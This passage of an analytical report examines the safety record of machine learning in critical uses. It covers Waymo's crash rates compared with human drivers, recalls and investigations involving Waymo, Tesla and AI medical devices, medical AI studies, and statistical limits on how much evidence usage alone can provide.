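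The FDA's discussion paper has the same problem. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes its proposal to assess generative devices partly as hospitals assess clinicians, by setting benchmarks and then confirming performance in clinical settings. The clinical step matters most, because an exam covers only some of the skills a job needs. Medical exams work reasonably well for people because those who pass usually have other abilities too, such as noticing that a patient looks ill. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar criticism of bar exams, which test knowledge of the law more than the ability to practise it.

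### Leveson's exclusion

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, thinks that for some uses waiting will not help. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she argues that only the most rigorous development methods belong in the command and control of nuclear weapons, and that therefore "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She sees no prospect of making AI trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future.

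She credits the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to simple mechanical safeguards that engineers could analyse completely. But complex software can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot followed instructions for a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software, which had not malfunctioned, switched to a live missile in a better position.

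That example involves ordinary software, so the argument is not specific to machine learning. Leveson accepts this and wants designers to minimise all software, though she concedes that they will no longer be able to avoid it in critical functions. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because engineers can at least read a written rule about choosing missiles and ask when it would go wrong.

Her case is especially strong for nuclear weapons because low-stakes use can provide little relevant evidence. A warning system could run for 50 years without facing a real attack, and nobody can stage a realistic one. The argument is weaker for a task like reading eye photographs, where doctors can check thousands of results against later examinations. A method could therefore deserve a licence for that task even if it should be permanently banned from nuclear weapons.

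### What a billion users can prove

More than a billion people now use AI, which suggests an argument that a long maturing period is no longer necessary. Earlier technologies needed decades to accumulate experience because so few copies were in use. If a billion people each use a chatbot for 10 minutes a day, together they produce

1,000,000,000 × 10 / 60 = 167 million hours a day

That is more than the roughly 124 million hours estimated earlier for the A320 family up to 2014. At this rate, it would take 18 days to reach the 3 billion hours needed to support aviation's strictest target.

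The arithmetic is right, and it shows that experience need not take decades to build up. If a chatbot gave dangerous instructions once in every million conversations, users would encounter the fault on the first day. But 3 billion hours of use are informative only if that use resembles the proposed role and someone records the failures. Most people use chatbots for tasks such as rewriting an email, which doesn't show how well a chatbot would manage insulin.

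Say each user asks one question a day, one question in 10,000 concerns the medical role in question, and one in 100 serious errors gets reported. The effective number of observations is then

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1,000 a day

After six months without a report, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors below 3/180,000, or one in 60,000 questions. That would still be valuable evidence, and far more than a trial with 124 patients can provide. But this limit assumes that every serious error is reported. If only one in 10,000 is reported, the limit rises to one in 600, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the true rate.

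Most errors probably go unrecorded. A patient who follows bad advice and gets worse may blame the illness. A GP who notices a wrong dose ignores it and carries on, much as operators replaced the Therac-20's blown fuses. The Nuffield Trust asks practices to report problems with AI tools, particularly those that led to errors in care, but GPs who bring their own tools may have nobody obvious to report to.

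Frequent updates can also leave too little time to find faults that appear slowly. Users ask a new version a billion questions on its first day, so obvious faults show up almost at once. But if a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a mole, a year may pass before a doctor finds the cancer. A company that replaces its model every six months will have withdrawn the version that made the mistake before anyone can count it.

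Makers of medical devices may not control when their products change, because a device built on another company's model can change when that company updates the model. The FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect such updates through contracts or technical controls. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes one option, which is to retest the modified device on the capabilities examined before its approval. Retesting would catch a loss of skill that the tests cover, but the modified device would still lack the old version's service history.

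Physical control is even further from chat. A chatbot user has time to read the answer, ask again or ignore it, just as a pilot in cruise has time to correct the autopilot. Waiting three seconds for a chat answer instead of half a second makes little difference, but a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in three seconds. A billion conversations contain almost no evidence about the effects of late answers, worn brakes or a camera covered in mud, so a language model that moves to a car or a robot has to build most of its record there from scratch.

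A large number of users also means that a new fault affects many people at once. If a new version gives seriously harmful advice once in 10 million questions, a billion questions on the first day would produce 100 such answers. By contrast, the first flight of NASA's F-8 put only its test pilot at risk. A company could release each version to 1% of its users first, which would reduce the first day's total to 10 million questions and the expected number of seriously harmful answers to one. This would help the other users only if somebody noticed the error before the company released the version to them.

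## How often does machine learning fail in safety-critical use, and is the rate falling?

Waymo's driverless taxis have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than Waymo's estimate for human drivers on similar streets. The rate has fallen since September 2025, but by so little that chance could explain it. No other safety-critical use of machine learning has as complete a record. Tesla and the makers of medical AI report some failures, but they seldom report how much their systems are used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

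### Driverless taxis and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo's comparison counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
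| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, though it used crash reports that US law requires and methods its researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal. To get the human figures, Waymo took police records of crashes in the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and divided the number of crashed cars by the miles people drove. It then gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes.

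For injuries, it also corrected for the 32% of such crashes that people never report to the police. The published rate of 3.77 implies that the police recorded about 2.56 per million miles:

2.56 / (1 − 0.32) = 3.77

Without this correction, Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction comes from national data, so it may be wrong for these cities.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles before a human driver hits it has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

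Waymo's rates and percentages imply 183 injury crashes. If chance is the only source of error, the true rate is between 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles with 95% confidence, or 79% to 85% below the human rate. Three crashes caused serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. That reduction could be from 85% to 99%.

These ranges don't account for some sources of error. Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report, so three late reports could double the count. It also can't adjust for time of day, even though people crash more often late at night.

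Empty taxis may also bias the comparison, because a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could get hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag are down by the same 82%. This suggests that empty seats explain little of the difference.

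### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes on public roads by automated cars of all companies and judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of the crashes that a person would have reported, in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

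IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The two studies agree less well on San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds and Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies measure different things, but Waymo's benchmark for the city is also very high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. If the true San Francisco figure were half of 6.71, Waymo's cars would still have 80% fewer injury crashes.

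Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims involving Waymo's cars were 92% less frequent than for drivers in general and 90% less frequent than for drivers of new cars with modern safety features. Because the two figures are so close, newer cars can't be the main reason for Waymo's better record.

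The reductions also vary by crash type in a way that makes sense. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues who work on Waymo's safety research, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction is still 96% after 271 million miles. For rear-end injury crashes, it is only 48%. IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the car in front, but that other drivers still often hit them from behind.

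### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful one. At first sight this is surprising, since 271 million miles is almost exactly the 275 million that RAND calculated in 2016. But RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, both after another vehicle hit the Waymo. With two deaths, the rule of three becomes a rule of 6.3:

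6.3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 578 million miles

At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported early in 2026, its cars would reach that mileage around the end of 2027 if nobody else died. This would show only that the cars are no worse than the average American driver in 2013. RAND's average also includes freeways and country roads, where the mix of fatal crashes differs from that on city streets.

The drop in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths will fall too, because most things that prevent severe crashes also prevent fatal ones. It is not conclusive, because a car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have one rare fault that kills people, such as driving into deep water.

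### One fault in thousands of cars

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026 and failed to come to a complete stop. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. A software fault is present in every car that runs the software, whereas a badly made brake part might affect perhaps one car in fifty.

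Waymo recalled its software at least three other times in 2025 and 2026:

- In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars with older software that might hit gates and chains across a road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025)).
- In December 2025 it recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus was still showing its stop signals (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)).
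- In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving (NHTSA (2026)).

None of these faults appears in the crash rates. The freeway fault can't, because the comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets. Passing a stopped school bus doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits a child, so the crash rate can be low even when cars do things that people would not tolerate in a human driver.

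Regulators also look at single events whose details don't appear in the statistics. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. In the crash rate this is one more injury among 183, but an investigator can ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down before seeing the child.

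A software recall can fix every car sooner than a mechanical one. Waymo owns its cars and had already updated them all by the time it filed the school-bus report, whereas American drivers can ignore a recall notice for years.

### Driver assistance and rival robotaxis

Public records on Tesla include crashes and investigations but no usable failure rate. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when needed. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that FSD had driven through red lights and broken other traffic laws, in an inquiry covering about 2.9 million vehicles (NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025)).

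A second investigation concerns fog, glare and other conditions that impair cameras. NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency moved the case to the stage that usually comes before a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

Deaths are still being reported. In June 2026, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes of this kind since 2016. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes in partly redacted federal filings in November 2026.

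Without the number of miles driven, these numbers can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous than an unaided driver. Nine crashes in poor visibility would be a bad record over 10 million miles of such driving but an excellent one over 10 billion. Tesla publishes its own safety figures, but Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that they may miss some of the worst crashes, because the company sometimes receives no data from the car.

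Even complete data would be hard to interpret, since people choose when to switch driver assistance on. Suppose drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets, and drive equally far on both, so that their average is 2.5. A system used only on freeways would have a rate of 1 even if it had no effect on crashes, and would look 60% safer than the average driver. Drivers also catch some of the system's mistakes, so the crash rate measures the driver and the system together.

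Tesla also runs robotaxis. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal standards (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petition relies on three links to video footage and reports no crashes.

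Companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, which does not require mileage. This comparison can show that one type of crash makes up an unusual share of a company's crashes, but not how often its cars crash.

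### Recalls of medical devices

In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Branden Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. The recalls involved 60 of the devices (6%). The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

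Most of the recalled devices had gone on sale without clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data. This fits the idea that a trial would have found the faults before the devices reached hospitals. But the FDA's usual route to market doesn't require new trials, so many devices that haven't been recalled also lack validation. Publicly traded companies made about half of all the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may be in more of a hurry to sell, or they may sell more complicated machines to more hospitals.

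The recalls also appear to come early partly because many of the 950 devices were new in 2024 and could only have had early recalls. A fair comparison would follow AI devices and ordinary ones for the same number of years after authorisation.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. A maker may recall a device after a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, or to correct a fault before it affects anyone. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many patients each device was used on, and the FDA doesn't collect that number.

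### A sepsis alarm and a breast-screening aid

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic, whose software holds the records of a large share of American patients, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts it. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alarm in 6,971, of which 843 were sepsis:

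Share of sepsis cases it caught: 843 / 2,552 = 33%

Share of alarms that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Doctors had already begun treating most of the 843 patients in good time. The model flagged only 183 patients whose treatment was late, which is one for every 38 alarms. A nurse who answers 37 useless alarms for each useful one will probably start to ignore the alarms.

Epic reported that its model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hospitals had used the model for years before outsiders measured how poorly it performed. Epic has since rebuilt it.

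The Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, tested software on a large scale before general use. It randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is standard. In the other, software scored each X-ray for risk. Two radiologists usually read only the highest-scoring X-rays, and one radiologist read the rest. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026.

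| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Cancers that appear between screenings are the important measure, because screening missed many of them. There were 12% fewer with AI, which could be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI-supported readings were about as safe as the usual ones and perhaps safer. They also produced no more false alarms, and in the interim results radiologists had 44% less reading work.

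Both systems look for a disease in hospital data, and staff can overrule both. They differ mainly in the evidence. Breast screening gives clear results, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years and is recorded in a cancer registry. In a hospital, doctors treat patients when they only suspect the disease, which changes the outcome the model was meant to predict. The screening trial also tested the software together with the radiologists who would use it, but its result may not apply in a country where only one radiologist already reads each X-ray.

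### When the language model is wrong

In a randomised trial in NEJM AI, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice errors in suggestions from ChatGPT. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using such tools and checking their answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnoses, and the others scored 85%.

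If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, they cost about 24 points in each of those cases. A real tool would be wrong much less than half the time. At one case in 20, the same effect would lower the average score by

24 × 1/20 = 1.2 points

which a tool that is usually helpful could easily make up for. However, doctors may check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right, so each rare error could do more damage than in the trial.

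A study at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health suggests that the benefits can be larger. OpenAI and Penda compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a language model that checked their notes and flagged possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the model. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients. But the clinicians made their decisions before seeing the model's feedback, which leaves less room for it to mislead them.

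Members of the public get much less out of the same technology. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in Nature Medicine in 2026, gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to decide what might be wrong. Given the full description, the language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The model users left out symptoms or didn't pick out the right suggestion from the reply. The models date from 2024 and later ones may ask better questions, but an exam score for a model working alone is clearly a poor guide to how patients will fare with it.

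Newer models are far more accurate, though less consistent than their scores suggest. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, they averaged 86%. This is about what one would expect from a model that makes its mistakes at random. If it is right 97% of the time, the chance of five right answers in a row is

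0.97⁵ = 86%

Such a model would make a mistake about every eight days if it read a diabetic patient's glucose figures four times a day. This is a pessimistic example, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Still, an 86% score would fail the loosest of the four safety integrity levels, which allows one failure in ten, while the strictest allows one in 10,000.

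### Where the crash rate is heading

Only Waymo has published enough successive reports to estimate a trend. The first row below comes from Waymo's figures for September 2025, a date that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) confirms. The next two rows come from Waymo's reports for December and March. The crash counts are calculated from the published rates and percentages.

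| Up to the end of | Total miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles so far | Per million miles since the previous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 156 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 183 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The table excludes an older report, Waymo (2024), which gave a 73% reduction in injury crashes after 22 million miles. In October 2024 the company changed both its definition of an injury crash and the way it calculates the human benchmark, according to the release notes in Waymo (2025), so the rise from 73% to the later 82% is not clear evidence of progress.

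Under Duane's law, the growth law for failure rates, the cumulative rate falls in proportion to t^(−α). From the first and last rows,

α = ln(0.739 / 0.675) / ln(271.3 / 127.2) = 0.12

An α of 0.12 is well below the usual engineering range of 0.2 to 0.6. At that value, halving the crash rate would take about 320 times the miles driven so far. The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on how just 183 crashes were divided between the earlier and later miles. The 95% range for α is −0.08 to 0.29, and a negative value would mean that the cars are getting worse.

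The projection for 1 billion miles has two steps. First comes the cumulative rate:

0.675 × (1,000 / 271.3)^(−0.12) = 0.58 per million miles

The rate at that point is 1 − α times the cumulative one:

0.88 × 0.58 = 0.51 per million miles

| α | Injury crashes per million miles, at 1 billion miles | Compared with human drivers today |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.81 | −79% |
| 0.12 | 0.51 | −86% |
| 0.29 | 0.33 | −91% |

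At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 1 billion miles around the end of 2029, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing. In all three rows, Waymo is far safer than human drivers, so the comparison depends much more on whether its present failure rate holds than on the trend.

The best case may be close to the limit. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were between a front and a rear bumper, and it was probably the other driver who ran into the Waymo in most of them. Engineers can reduce these somewhat by making the car brake more predictably, but they can't fix the driver behind. If all 88 were unavoidable, the rate could never fall below

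88 / 271.3 = 0.32 per million miles

Duane's law assumes that conditions stay the same, but Waymo keeps moving into new cities. So far this has done little to raise the crash rate. Injury crashes in Atlanta, the newest city in the data, run at 0.81 per million miles, slightly below Los Angeles at 0.86. But none of the five areas gets much snow. If the next 100 million miles were in snowy cities at twice the present rate, the cumulative rate would rise to 0.86, higher than in any report so far. The number of crashes will grow with the fleet in any case. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes in Los Angeles tripled while the rate per mile fell.

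New software could raise the injury rate without these figures showing it, because Waymo combines the miles driven by all its versions. If a faulty release tripled the injury rate but drove only 5 million miles before Waymo withdrew it, it would cause about 10 injury crashes instead of 3. That would raise the count for April to June from 27 to 34, the same as for January to March, so the quarterly totals would not look unusual. Waymo does test each release before using it, and its engineers can examine individual crashes well before a quarterly rate would reveal a problem.

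Shared faults are the hardest to allow for. The projection treats crashes as separate events, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same hour. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and so many Waymos stopped in the streets that the company suspended its service. Stopping was fairly harmless, but a shared mistake could also injure people. If a storm flooded the roads ahead of 1% of the 3,791 cars in the flood recall, they all drove in, and somebody was hurt in a quarter of them, there would be about nine injury crashes in one evening, a third of what the whole fleet had from April to June. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles before it meets such an event, and its crash rate does not reflect the risk until then.
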